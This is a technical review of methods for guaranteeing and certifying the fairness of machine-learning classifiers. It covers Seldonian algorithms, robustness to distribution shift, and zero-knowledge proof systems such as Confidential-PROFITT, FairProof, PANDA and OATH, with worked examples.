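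The basic algorithm splits the data into two parts. Candidate selection uses the first part, 20% of the records in the regression experiments, to find an accurate model that is also likely to pass the safety test. The safety test uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's unfairness. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The algorithm tests only one candidate on the second part, so the test needs no correction for the number of models tried during candidate selection.

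Users can define fairness in many ways, and may set two requirements that no useful model can satisfy together. The algorithm should then nearly always return no solution. It also returns no solution when the sample is too small, so this result alone does not tell the user whether to collect more data or change the requirements. Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping the existing decision process when the algorithm returns no solution, although that process may also be unfair.

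The guarantee counts "No Solution Found" as fair, which limits what we can conclude about a model that passes the safety test. Suppose every candidate for some task is unfair, and the test wrongly passes 5% of them. The algorithm satisfies a guarantee that allows a 5% failure rate, yet every model it returns is unfair. Interpreting a returned model therefore requires knowing how often the algorithm finds a solution, as well as its failure rate.

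A safety test based on Hoeffding's inequality is strictly valid but needs a lot of data. Quasi-Seldonian algorithms use approximate methods, such as Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution. On artificial data about job applicants, the strict version needed about 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the quasi-Seldonian version needed about 10,000.

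### Predicting students' grades

The main fairness experiment used records of 43,303 students at a university in Brazil. The task was to predict their grade point average (GPA), on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. Unfairness was the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women, with a limit of 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with differences of 0.27 or 0.28. The quasi-Seldonian version of linear regression reduced the difference to 0.03, with a slightly larger average squared error. Penalizing unfairness during training worked only with the right penalty. One setting left a difference of 0.26, and a penalty ten times larger reduced it to 0.04.

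The algorithm trained 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and always returned a solution. These runs are weak evidence about the failure rate because their training sets were almost identical. The result also depends on the approximate test. Prediction errors can range from −4 to 4, so Hoeffding's inequality would have added a margin of more than 0.08, and no model could have met the limit of 0.05.

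A second experiment tested classifiers that predicted whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues drew 250 training sets of each size and tried five definitions of fairness, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Both the strict and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm exceeded the limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. Two established methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often returned unfair classifiers when the training set was small, even under definitions they were designed to enforce.

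This experiment set loose limits, permitting gaps of 0.15 for demographic parity, 0.2 for equal opportunity and 0.35 for equalized odds. Under the demographic parity limit, a classifier could predict success for 60% of men and 45% of women and still pass. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms were about as accurate as the best alternatives. On small training sets, they were sometimes less accurate and often returned no solution.

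### Later finite-sample methods

*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) applies a similar idea to data in the form of curves. Its method, Fair-FLDA, sets its safety margin by repeatedly splitting the data, for example 100 times, and checking how often the gap exceeds the limit. On data from a US health survey, the gap stayed within the limit as often as required, except for one slight violation. This empirical check gives weaker assurance than a bound proved for a fixed sample size. FRG, from *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), extends the Seldonian split to representations and can also return no solution.

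*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that a third party has already trained. The safety test alone could still assess such a model if nobody had used the held-out records to build it. But the test could only accept or reject the model, whereas FaiREE can adjust the model's thresholds.

### When the sample misrepresents the population

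These guarantees need independent records from the population that the classifier will serve, with correct group labels. Suppose two groups are the same size and 5% of each have the other group's label. A true gap of 0.10 would then be measured as about 0.09, even with a larger sample. Measuring equal opportunity also requires outcomes, and a bank sees repayments only from people who received loans, so its records may not represent all applicants. Customers must also trust the bank to do the calculation honestly, a problem that zero-knowledge methods such as OATH address.

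Populations also change, and *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) shows that classifiers trained on 2014 data from US states could become less accurate and further from demographic parity on 2018 data. The paper bounds how much group fairness can worsen after a shift of limited size, whatever its cause, but the user has to supply the limit on the shift.

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, extend the Seldonian approach to one kind of change. They assume that the shares of some demographic groups change, but that people within each group stay the same on average. Suppose a classifier has these approval rates, and men and women are equally common among both Black and White applicants:

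| | Women | Men | Overall, 50% women | Overall, 80% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30% | 60% | 45% | 36% |
| White applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the share of women rises to 80%, the gap between Black and White applicants grows from 5 to 14 percentage points, although the classifier has not changed.

Shifty corrects for this by reweighting the held-out records. In the example, each woman's record gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each man's a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted rates are unbiased estimates of the rates after the shift, and the safety test uses them to calculate its bound. If users do not know the future shares, they can give a range, such as 40% to 80% women. Shifty then searches the range for the highest upper bound and returns the model only if that bound is within the limit.

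Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on Adult, measuring fairness by race while the sex distribution shifted, and on the Brazilian student data, measuring fairness by sex while the race distribution shifted. Its models remained fair after the shift, while those of earlier methods sometimes did not. With enough training data, Shifty's models were as accurate as models without a fairness guarantee. But the researchers created the shifts by resampling a fixed population, which ensured that their assumption about the shift was true. The tested version also uses Student's t-test, which makes the guarantee approximate.

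Shifty's guarantee may fail if people within a group change, or if the groups' future shares fall outside the user's range. For example, a recession could make one group less likely to repay loans. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies this kind of change, where the rate of good outcomes changes within a group but the features of people with the same outcome keep the same distribution. Equalized odds still holds exactly after such a change, while demographic parity can fail. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. If half of each group would repay, it accepts 50% of each. If the repayment rate in one group falls to 30%, it accepts only 38% of that group, which creates a demographic parity gap of 0.12 even though the classifier still satisfies equalized odds.

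A change in the protected groups' shares of the population leaves the demographic parity gap unchanged, but it can alter the overall approval rate. If a classifier approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, the overall rate falls steadily from 80% to 40% as the second group's share rises from 0% to 100%. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) bounds both the gap and the distance between the overall rate and a chosen target. With high probability, the second bound holds simultaneously for every group share in a set range, so the user does not need to predict the future share. The method trains classifiers on data reweighted to represent different shares and combines their outputs.

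On Adult and COMPAS, this method kept the overall rate closer to the target than any other method Taturyan and colleagues tested. It lost more accuracy than the others on Adult when the demographic parity limit was strict. They also trained classifiers on Californian census data and tested them in 11 other states. Their method again stayed closest to the target, but its approval rate still varied with the states' racial composition because the states differed in more than group sizes.

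## Confidential-PROFITT: proving that a secret decision tree was trained fairly

Customers will believe a bound calculated from held-out records only if they trust whoever calculated it. A bank could bring in an outside auditor, but in *Confidential-PROFITT* (2023), Shamsabadi and colleagues point out two drawbacks of auditing a finished model. The result may depend heavily on which test records the auditor picks, as it did in Ehyaei and colleagues' experiments, and the bank may have to reveal its model or training data.

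Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore certify the training instead. Their method combines an algorithm that trains decision trees under a fairness limit with a zero-knowledge proof that the tree meets the limit on its own training data, which an auditor can check without seeing the tree or the data.

### Limiting what each split reveals

A standard way to train a tree is to pick splits by information gain, which uses entropy to measure how mixed a set of records is. If a share p of the records belongs to one of two classes, the entropy in bits is

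H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when the classes are equally common and 0 when everyone belongs to the same class. The gain from a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two branches, weighted by their sizes.

A split's gain is usually calculated for the labels, but the same formula works for a protected attribute, as *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) explains. A split's gain for sex measures how much you learn about someone's sex from the branch they follow. Confidential-PROFITT limits this gain at every node of the tree, and the owner can choose how strict the limit is. Two earlier fair-tree methods had no setting for trading accuracy against fairness, according to the same 2021 paper.

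Suppose a bank has records of eight men and eight women, and half of each group repaid their loans. It is considering two first splits:

| First split | Gain for repayment | Gain for sex | Correct decisions | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works part-time | 0.205 bits | 0.205 bits | 12 of 16 | 0.5 |
| Income at most $30,000 | 0.124 bits | 0.013 bits | 11 of 16 | 0.125 |

Ordinary training would choose the first split because it predicts repayment better. But most part-time workers in these records are women, so a limit of 0.015 bits rules out that split and leaves the one on income. In this case, the limit results in one fewer correct decision and reduces the gap by three quarters.

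*Exploring the Design Space of Fair Tree Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes other ways to include fairness in the choice of split. One method balances label purity against the gain for the protected attribute, and another maximizes the gain for the label while enforcing a fairness threshold. A fixed threshold is convenient for a proof because the auditor can check a definite condition at each node.

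### From the splits to the whole tree

Shamsabadi and colleagues found in experiments that limiting the gain at each node makes the final tree less unfair. Standard information theory helps to explain this. Let I be the total information that a person's leaf gives about their group. Then

I = the sum, over all splits, of (share of records that reach the split) × (gain for the protected attribute at that split).

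A decision depends only on the leaf, so it cannot reveal more about the group than the leaf does. If the two groups are the same size, a result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

demographic parity gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 × I) ≈ 1.18 √I.

If every split has a gain of at most τ and nobody passes through more than d splits, I is at most dτ, and the gap is at most 1.18 √(dτ). The bound is looser when the groups differ in size. If one group makes up 10% of the records, for example, the factor rises from 1.18 to 1.96.

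This inequality requires strict limits for deep trees. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 between two groups of equal size, the limit must be about 0.0036 bits for a tree with two levels, 0.0014 for five levels and 0.0007 for ten. Halving the permitted gap divides the limit by four. These are worst-case figures, and many trees with a looser limit would also have a small gap.

With a limit of zero, the gap disappears. *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) proves that if every split is independent of the protected attribute among the people who reach it, the tree's decisions are also independent of that attribute. Few useful splits meet this condition exactly.

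Even a harmless split can fail a strict limit in a small branch. In a branch with n records, a feature unrelated to sex still has an average gain for sex of roughly 0.72/n bits by chance. For 100 records, that is 0.007 bits, twice the limit of 0.0036. A strict limit can therefore stop a tree from growing in branches with few records, which may lower its accuracy.

The limit also excludes some trees with no demographic parity gap. For example, a tree could separate men from women at the first split, then approve half of the men by income and half of the women by age. The approval rates are equal, but the first split has a gain of 1 bit for sex, so the tree fails any limit below 1 bit. Many people would welcome this exclusion because the tree openly applies different rules to men and women.

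### The proof, step by step

The owner first trains the tree. It then proves the tree's fairness in an order that Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, summarize:

1. The owner commits to the tree and to the training data.
2. It proves in zero knowledge which path each committed record takes through the committed tree.
3. It proves that these paths satisfy the fairness bounds for the whole tree and the additional limits at the intermediate nodes.
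4. The auditor checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

Suppose the bank adds a second split, on age, to the income split above. The tree now sends its 16 training records to three leaves:

| Leaf | Decision | Men (of whom repaid) | Women (of whom repaid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at most $30,000 | refuse | 2 (0) | 3 (1) |
| Higher income, age at most 25 | refuse | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Higher income, age over 25 | grant | 5 (4) | 4 (3) |

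The favourable leaf holds five of the eight men and four of the eight women. The gap is therefore 5/8 − 4/8 = 0.125, and the owner can prove that it is at most 0.125.

Both splits also meet the node limit of 0.015 bits. The income split has a gain of 0.0132 bits for sex. The age split has a gain of 0.0013 bits, but only 11 of the 16 records reach it, so the total is 0.0132 + (11/16) × 0.0013 ≈ 0.0141 bits. With this total, the inequality gives a gap of at most 0.14, which is close to the true gap. Knowing only that both splits meet the limit gives a weaker bound of 0.20. Counting the records in the favourable leaf gives the exact gap for this tree.

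A zero-knowledge proof can let an auditor check such a count without seeing it. Many zero-knowledge systems use commitments that anyone can add together without opening them. For example, the owner could commit to a 1 for each man in the favourable leaf and a 0 for each other man. Adding the eight commitments gives a commitment to 5, but the auditor never sees the 5. The owner also has to prove that every hidden value b is either 0 or 1, by showing that b(b − 1) = 0, and that it matches the record's path.

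If n₁ men and n₀ women are in the data, and f₁ and f₀ of them get favourable decisions, the final condition for a limit α is

|f₁n₀ − f₀n₁| ≤ αn₀n₁.

This avoids division, which is awkward in many proof systems. In the example, the left side is 5 × 8 − 4 × 8 = 8, and the right side is 0.125 × 8 × 8 = 8, so the condition holds with equality.

The method also supports equalized odds, which requires separate counts for people who repaid and people who did not. The example tree does worse on this measure. It approves all four men who repaid but three of the four women who did, so the true positive rates differ by 0.25. The false positive rate is 0.25 for both men and women.

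Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, Communities and Crime, and Default Credit, a dataset about whether credit card customers in Taiwan will miss a payment. A company could certify its tree in less than two minutes, under either definition of fairness. They also extended the method to ensembles of trees.

### What the auditor learns

If the proof succeeds, the auditor learns that the committed tree satisfies the stated fairness limits on the committed records. The limits are public because they are part of the statement the owner proves. In the example, the auditor does not learn that the tree uses income and age, where the thresholds are, who the 16 people were, or that the counts were five and four. The auditor also cannot tell whether the gap is exactly 0.125 or smaller.

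The proof does not reveal the tree's accuracy either, which is 13 correct decisions out of 16 in the example. An auditor who wants evidence that the tree is useful needs a separate proof of its accuracy.

The auditor checks the paths of the records through the finished tree, so a tree that meets the conditions passes however the owner found it. "Trained fairly" therefore means less than it may suggest. *ZKBoost* (2026) deals with a different claim, that an owner trained an XGBoost model correctly on a committed dataset. This proof rules out mistakes and shortcuts in the training, but correct training with an ordinary algorithm can still produce an unfair model.

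Customers who were not part of the audit may want evidence too. In an interactive proof, the verifier sends the prover random challenges, and a record of the exchange may not convince anyone else. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* provides a proof for decision trees that anyone can check without contacting the owner.

A bank could also certify one tree and use another. To rule this out, the bank can use the commitment to prove in zero knowledge that each customer's decision came from the certified tree, but every decision needs a new proof. *OATH* (2024), whose method also covers a model in use, lists Confidential-PROFITT as certifying only training.

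### The honest-data assumption

Cryptography can prove that the owner did a stated calculation correctly on the committed data, but not where those data came from. Confidential-PROFITT therefore assumes that the owner commits to its real training data. The auditor cannot check this by reading the records, because the method keeps them secret.

Because of this assumption, the certificate only partly fixes the first drawback of ordinary audits. It no longer depends on the auditor's choice of test data, but it does depend on the training data, which the owner supplies. The Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* (2023) includes the claim that certificates can show companies "are using AI in a fair and ethical way". That claim is much broader than what the certificate proves, which is a bound on the difference between two groups' rates in a company's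 own records. The article adds that the researchers were working on similar certificates for data collection and for models in use.

Even completely honest data do not turn the proved gap into a bound for future applicants. The margins of error for a held-out sample do not apply, because the owner used the same records to choose the tree. A valid margin has to allow for every tree that the training could have produced. Suppose there are 10,000 people from each group and 22,000 possible splits, all fixed in advance, and the bank wants 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality then gives these margins:

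| Records used to measure the gap | Possible excess of the true gap |
|---|---|
| Held-out records | 0.030 |
| Training records, full tree with two levels | 0.086 |
| Training records, full tree with six levels | 0.37 |

The margin grows because a full two-level tree already allows more than 10¹⁴ combinations of splits and labels, and a larger tree allows far more. For a small tree and a large, honest training set, the training gap is still informative. For a deep tree, the true gap could be 0.42 even if the proved gap is 0.05. These margins are cautious, and the true gap may be much closer to the proved one, but the zero-knowledge proof doesn't reduce them.

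Luck and colleagues found in July 2026 that several certification schemes of this kind, including Confidential-PROFITT, do not guarantee fairness on fresh data.

### Independent audit data

As a remedy, they propose running the audit on data independent of both the model and its training data. The owner can commit to the tree first, and the auditor can then draw a new sample from the population the tree will serve. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed tree's approval rates on this sample are close enough. The tree stays secret, and the margins for held-out records apply again.

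The auditor also needs fresh data for later audits, because once an owner has learned much of an audit dataset, their new trees may no longer be independent of it. Public benchmarks such as Adult and COMPAS are unsuitable for the same reason. Using fresh data takes more work than proving a statement about training data, because someone has to keep finding representative people. An equalized odds audit also needs their true outcomes, which for a loan may take years to emerge.

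Luck and colleagues suggest replacing the training records in Confidential-PROFITT's proof with records the auditor has sampled, but they leave the details to future work. Changing the dataset would not be enough, because the proof includes checks at intermediate nodes. Even if a sample is large enough to estimate the whole tree's approval rates, only a few of the people in it may reach a node deep in the tree, so the gain measured there could be far from its true value.

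Masserova and colleagues apply the idea of independent data in AudiFair, which covers decision trees as well as larger models. It combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, which lets parties who don't trust each other generate random numbers that none of them can control. They can then produce the audit data transparently, so a dishonest party cannot manipulate the test. The audit happens before anyone uses the model on real customers, whereas OATH also relies on customers' queries, and FairProof issues a separate certificate to each customer.

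## FairProof: proving to each person that a secret network treats them fairly

Confidential-PROFITT's proof covers group rates, so an applicant cannot tell from it how the model treated them personally. FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues, gives each applicant a certificate along with the decision. The certificate states a radius, and everyone within that distance of the applicant gets the same decision, whatever their protected attribute. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the bank calculated the radius correctly from a neural network that the applicant never sees.

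FairProof gives a local certificate of individual fairness. It calculates how much someone can differ from a given person before the decision might change. With Silva, the user instead decides in advance who counts as similar, and the verifier checks whether they all get the same decision. FairProof works on trained networks without changing them, so it doesn't affect their accuracy.

### From a decision boundary to a radius

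For a person x and a radius ε, the certificate states that

C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in the unprotected features. Protected attributes do not count towards it, so they can take any values in x′.

Yadav and colleagues reduce this to a robustness problem. For each value of the protected attribute, they hold that value fixed and find the distance from the person to the nearest point where the decision changes. The smallest of these distances is the radius.

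Suppose a bank calculates a score from two features,

0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + offset,

and approves anyone with a score of at least 0. The offset is −1.0 for group A and −1.6 for group B. For an applicant with features (2, 1), the first two terms add up to 2.0, so the score is 1.0 in group A and 0.4 in group B. In a linear model, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Here that length is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the distances are also 1.0 and 0.4.

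The radius is therefore 0.4. The nearest point on group B's boundary is (1.76, 0.68), and the bank would refuse a member of group B just beyond it.

Suppose there is also a group C with an offset of −2.3. The same applicant would score −0.3 in group C, and the bank would refuse them. No radius is valid, not even 0, because changing the group alone changes the decision.

The published pseudocode gets this case wrong because it returns the smallest distance to a boundary without checking that the decision is the same for every protected value. It would return group C's distance, 0.3, as the radius for someone whose decision depends on their group. Worse, a network that approved nearly everyone in one group and refused nearly everyone in another could get very large radii, because most people would be far from the boundary in both groups. The bank could fix this by also proving the decision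 for each protected value and issuing no certificate if the decisions differ.

The method also needs a finite list of protected values, so a bank has to divide a continuous attribute such as age into bands. Each combination of values requires its own search, so two sexes, five races and eight age bands would require 80 searches.

### Searching a network region by region

In a ReLU network, people whose data activate the same neurons fall in the same region, a polytope whose flat walls are called facets. The network is linear within each region, so the distance to a decision boundary there is as easy to calculate as in the linear example, but the nearest boundary may be in another region.

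Checking every wall on the decision boundary is exponential in the number of neurons. FairProof therefore uses GeoCert, a search that Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, designed to start at the person and work outwards:

1. Find the region that contains the person and list the distance to each of its walls.
2. Take the nearest wall on the list. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
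3. Otherwise, cross the wall into the neighbouring region, add the walls of that region to the list, and repeat step 2.

For example, suppose the first region has walls at distances 0.2 and 0.7, neither on the decision boundary. The search crosses the wall at 0.2 and finds two new walls, at 0.5 and 0.9. If the wall at 0.5 is on the decision boundary, the search stops without crossing the walls at 0.7 and 0.9. No part of the decision boundary can be closer, because a straight line to it would cross only walls nearer than 0.5, and the search would already have crossed those.

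GeoCert usually visits a small share of the regions, but its worst-case running time is exponential. Jordan and colleagues note that, from the start, the search gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and that this bound rises as the search proceeds. A bank could in principle stop early and certify the current bound as a smaller radius, but FairProof's protocol always continues to the boundary.

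Finding the exact distance to a wall requires an optimization program that would take a lot of computation to verify in zero knowledge. FairProof replaces the exact distance with the distance to the infinite plane that contains the wall, which takes only simple arithmetic. If the person is at (0, 0) and the wall runs from (3, 4) to (3, 6), the wall is 5 away, but the line that contains it is only 3 away. The certified radius can therefore be too small but not too large.

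### What the bank proves

Before serving any customers, the bank publishes a commitment to the network's weights. It also finds a point inside every region and on every wall, which reduces the computation needed for later proofs. The bank does this only once, but the number of regions can be exponential.

When someone applies, the bank proves five things about the search, without revealing the weights:

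- The first region contains the applicant and comes from the committed network.
- The distances to the walls are correct.
- Each new region also comes from the committed network and shares the wall that the search has just crossed. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of exactly one neuron, which makes this easy to check.
- Each wall that the search crosses is not on the decision boundary, and the last one is. On the boundary, the network's outputs for the two labels are equal.
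- The search always takes the nearest wall on the list.

It then proves that the certified radius is the smallest result over all protected values and that the committed network produced the applicant's decision. The proof covers only the regions that the search visited, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole calculation in zero knowledge.

Because the proof includes the decision, the bank cannot certify one network and use another. All applicants get decisions from the same network, as long as they check their proofs against the same published commitment. Yadav and colleagues left implementing the commitment to other work, so their reported times probably do not include the time it adds.

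The applicant learns the number of layers and neurons, which are public, and how many walls the search examined for each protected value. The radius also reveals something about the network. In the linear example with groups A and B, applicants at (2, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 2) get radii of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2. Anyone who compares these certificates can work out the secret weights, 0.6 and 0.8, because they are the amounts that one more unit of the first and second features adds to the radius.

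Copying a neural network would take many more certificates because its weights differ from region to region. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that people might find ways to exploit the system and expose the weights. A bank could reduce this risk by rounding each radius down, since any smaller radius is also valid.

### Proof times and sizes

The experiments used tiny networks, with two hidden layers and six or ten hidden neurons in total. The protected attribute was sex in Adult and Default Credit, and whether someone was a foreign worker in German Credit. The table shows averages for 100 people from each test set, measured without parallel computing. "Prepared in advance" is the time for parts of the proof that the bank can generate before the person applies.

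| Dataset | Neurons per layer | Walls examined | Prepared in advance | After the application | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 and 4 | 13 | 0.7 min | 1.2 min | 0.8 s | 43 KB |
| German Credit | 4 and 2 | 40 | 3.6 min | 4.9 min | 4.6 s | 98 KB |
| Default Credit | 2 and 4 | 25 | 1.1 min | 2.1 min | 2.1 s | 52 KB |
| Default Credit | 4 and 2 | 28 | 2.3 min | 3.5 min | 3.2 s | 76 KB |
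| Adult | 4 and 2 | 41 | 1.7 min | 3.9 min | 4.1 s | 100 KB |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | 38 | 1.3 min | 3.9 min | 3.0 s | 181 KB |

A customer can check a proof quickly on an ordinary computer. Generating one takes about five to eight seconds per wall after the application arrives, so the total time depends mainly on how far the search goes. The slowest part is proving whether each wall is on the decision boundary. At four minutes per applicant, 1,000 applications would take about 66 hours on one processor core, although the bank could divide them among many cores.

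FairQuant, which needs access to the weights, has analysed networks with 10,000 neurons. Yadav and colleagues concede that FairProof may not be practical for very large networks, and suggest verifying only the final layers. The radius would then measure distance between the outputs of the earlier layers, so two applicants with nearly the same income and savings could be far apart on that measure.

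### The radii of "fair" and "unfair" networks

Yadav and colleagues tested whether the certificates distinguish fair networks from unfair ones by varying the weight decay, a training penalty that pushes weights towards 0. Earlier research had found that overfitted networks tend to be less fair, so the team called networks with strong weight decay "fair" and those without it "unfair". They standardized the features, so a distance of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation in a single feature. The table shows the average radius.

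| Dataset | Neurons per layer | "Fair" network | "Unfair" network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4 and 2 | 20.26 | 0.51 |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | 10.72 | 0.65 |
| Default Credit | 4 and 2 | 9.64 | 0.33 |
| Default Credit | 8 and 2 | 15.35 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | 4 and 2 | 8.41 | 0.41 |
| German Credit | 8 and 2 | 10.42 | 0.37 |

The difference is large in every row, but it is weak evidence that the radius measures fairness. Weight decay makes a network less sensitive to all its inputs, which tends to move the decision boundary away from people even if the protected attribute never affected its decisions. The experiment included no separate measure of the networks' fairness.

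The largest radii also suggest that some of the "fair" networks were useless. Two people with different decisions must be further apart than either person's radius. With 100 unrelated standardized features, two random people are typically about √200 ≈ 14 apart, and with fewer features they are closer. The smaller Adult network's radii average 20.26 with a standard deviation of only 0.93, so it probably gave almost everyone the same decision. Yadav and colleagues do not report the accuracy of any network, which would have shown whether it was useless.

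### What a radius tells an applicant

The average radius of 0.51 for the smaller "unfair" Adult network covers people whose ages differ by up to 6.7 years, if everything else except sex is the same. A difference in any other feature besides sex reduces the permitted age difference.

If the bank has checked the decision for every protected value, even a tiny radius proves that changing only the applicant's recorded sex would not have changed the outcome. Someone who suspects that the bank refused them because of their sex might want this assurance.

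A small radius is also ambiguous, because every useful classifier has a decision boundary and people close to it get small radii however fair the classifier is. In the linear example, if the bank removed its bias by setting both offsets to −1.6, the applicant's radius would still be 0.4, because group B's boundary would not have moved. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the certificate whether the model favours group A or ignores the group altogether.

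The separate distances for each group would reveal the bias, since they are 1.0 and 0.4 in the biased model and 0.4 and 0.4 in the corrected one. But FairProof certifies only the smallest distance, and publishing them all would disclose more about the network. A radius can also be small because the distances to walls are approximate.

A large radius can be bad news for someone the bank has refused, because it means that moderate changes in income or savings would not have helped.

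The choice of distance matters as much as the size of the radius. FairProof's experiments standardize the unprotected features and weight them equally, so a difference of one standard deviation in income counts as much as the same difference in any other unprotected feature. Yadav and colleagues say an expert could provide a distance suited to the task.

Like the CAT relation, FairProof can miss discrimination through proxies. Two people who differ in a standardized yes-or-no feature are at least 2 apart. If each marital role has its own column, a husband and a wife differ in two such columns and are at least 2.8 apart. The average radii of the "unfair" networks are all below 0.7, so a typical certificate would not compare husbands with wives.

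Applicants may not notice such limits. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. Fairness certificates have a similar weakness, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company might use FairProof for fairwashing.

### Proofs for larger networks

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a zero-knowledge system for networks with up to 2.9 million parameters, compared with around 100 for FairProof. PANDA proves only local robustness, although the paper describes it as proving fairness too. It shows that a person's label stays the same if no feature changes by more than a chosen amount ε. For a small ε, this does not cover the same person with a different protected attribute.

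A bank could use FairProof's reduction to turn these proofs into a fairness certificate. It would generate one robustness proof for each protected value and show that the label is the same in all of them. Zhong and colleagues report no such experiment.

PANDA avoids searching through regions by using CROWN, a verifier that bounds each neuron's output between two linear formulas. The owner runs CROWN outside the zero-knowledge proof, commits to the weights and intermediate results, and then proves the results are correct. Doubling the number of neurons in every layer multiplies PANDA's worst-case running time by about eight, whereas in FairProof it can square the number of regions.

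PANDA also supports S-shaped activation functions, such as the sigmoid, which FairProof cannot handle. For these functions, the owner has to prove that a straight line stays above or below a curve over a whole interval. The line comes closest to the curve, or crosses it by the most, either at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has at most two points with a given slope, so checking those and the two ends, four points in all, is enough.

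For a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits, generating a proof took just under four minutes and checking it took 10 seconds. With sigmoid neurons, generating the proof took five and a half minutes and checking it took 14 seconds.

Zhong and colleagues also ran FairProof on a digit network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. The preparation took 32 minutes. Of five attempts to generate a proof, four exceeded an hour and one ran out of memory at 512 GB. The only network on which both systems worked was FairProof's Adult network with layers of eight and two neurons, which they tested on one person:

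| | FairProof | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the proof | 66 s | 35 s |
| Checking the proof | 0.02 s | 1.2 s |
| Proof size | 19 KB | 4 MB |

PANDA would probably no longer generate proofs faster if it had to prove fairness on this network, because it would need two proofs, one for each value of sex, taking about 70 seconds in total. Its main advantage is that it can handle much larger networks.

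PANDA has weaknesses that matter for a certificate. CROWN is incomplete, and it certified 54 of 100 cases for a network that classifies medical questions and 3 of 100 for one that detects text written by robots. PANDA also rounds the network's numbers to integers. Zhong and colleagues measured the resulting errors but did not prove a limit on them, so a valid proof does not strictly guarantee that even the rounded network is robust. Zhong and colleagues credit Azkaban, another 2026 system, with a sound treatment of rounding, but it is slower and has larger proofs.

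The PANDA code that Zhong and colleagues tested is not zero-knowledge, so a bank could not use it to keep its weights secret. They estimate that a zero-knowledge version would slow down proof generation by only a small constant factor.

Random testing may be an alternative that takes less computation. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) builds on FairProof and GeoCert but runs the network forward inside the proof, using randomness that the verifier can check. The guarantee is probabilistic, and random tests can miss a small area where the decision changes.

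All these zero-knowledge systems hide the network but not the applicant's record, which the bank needs to generate the proof. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, hide both by having the network's owner and the data's owner run CROWN together on encrypted values. This takes 0.1 to 200 seconds and gives the same results as ordinary CROWN. However, the security guarantee assumes both sides follow the protocol, so it does not protect an applicant from a bank that cheats in the calculation.

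## OATH and FairZK: proving group fairness of larger secret models

A zero-knowledge proof that a large network produced a given answer can take minutes. Mystique, a proof system for neural networks that doesn't address fairness, takes about nine minutes per answer for ResNet-101, an image network with 42.5 million parameters. At that rate, proving one answer for each of a million customers would take 17 years of computing time. FairProof takes about four minutes per applicant for a network with only 130 parameters.

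Two systems avoid proving every answer. With *OATH*, a company answers its customers normally and later proves that a random sample of the answers was correct. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a bound on unfairness from the model's weights, so it needs no individual answers. Both systems concern group fairness, as Confidential-PROFITT does.

### The three phases of OATH

OATH involves a provider (such as a bank), its clients and an auditor. The model can be any classifier that scores people, as long as there is a zero-knowledge proof of its calculations.

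1. **Certification.** The bank commits to its model and to a calibration dataset. It chooses a score threshold for each group, following Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method, and commits to the thresholds. It then proves that the demographic parity gap on the calibration data is at most a public limit θ.
2. **Service.** Each applicant sends the bank a signed application, and the bank returns a signed decision. The applicant then sends the auditor a hash (a short fingerprint) of the application, the decision and the random numbers used, which acts as a commitment.
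3. **Audit.** The bank commits to its records of all the applications and decisions. It counts each group's approvals in zero knowledge and proves that the gap is at most θ. The auditor then draws a random sample of ν records from each group. For each one, the bank proves that the committed model gives the recorded decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash.

The counting covers every record, but it is fast because it only involves simple arithmetic. Only the sampled records need the slow proof of the model's calculation. If a record doesn't match its hash, the signatures show whether the bank or the applicant cheated.

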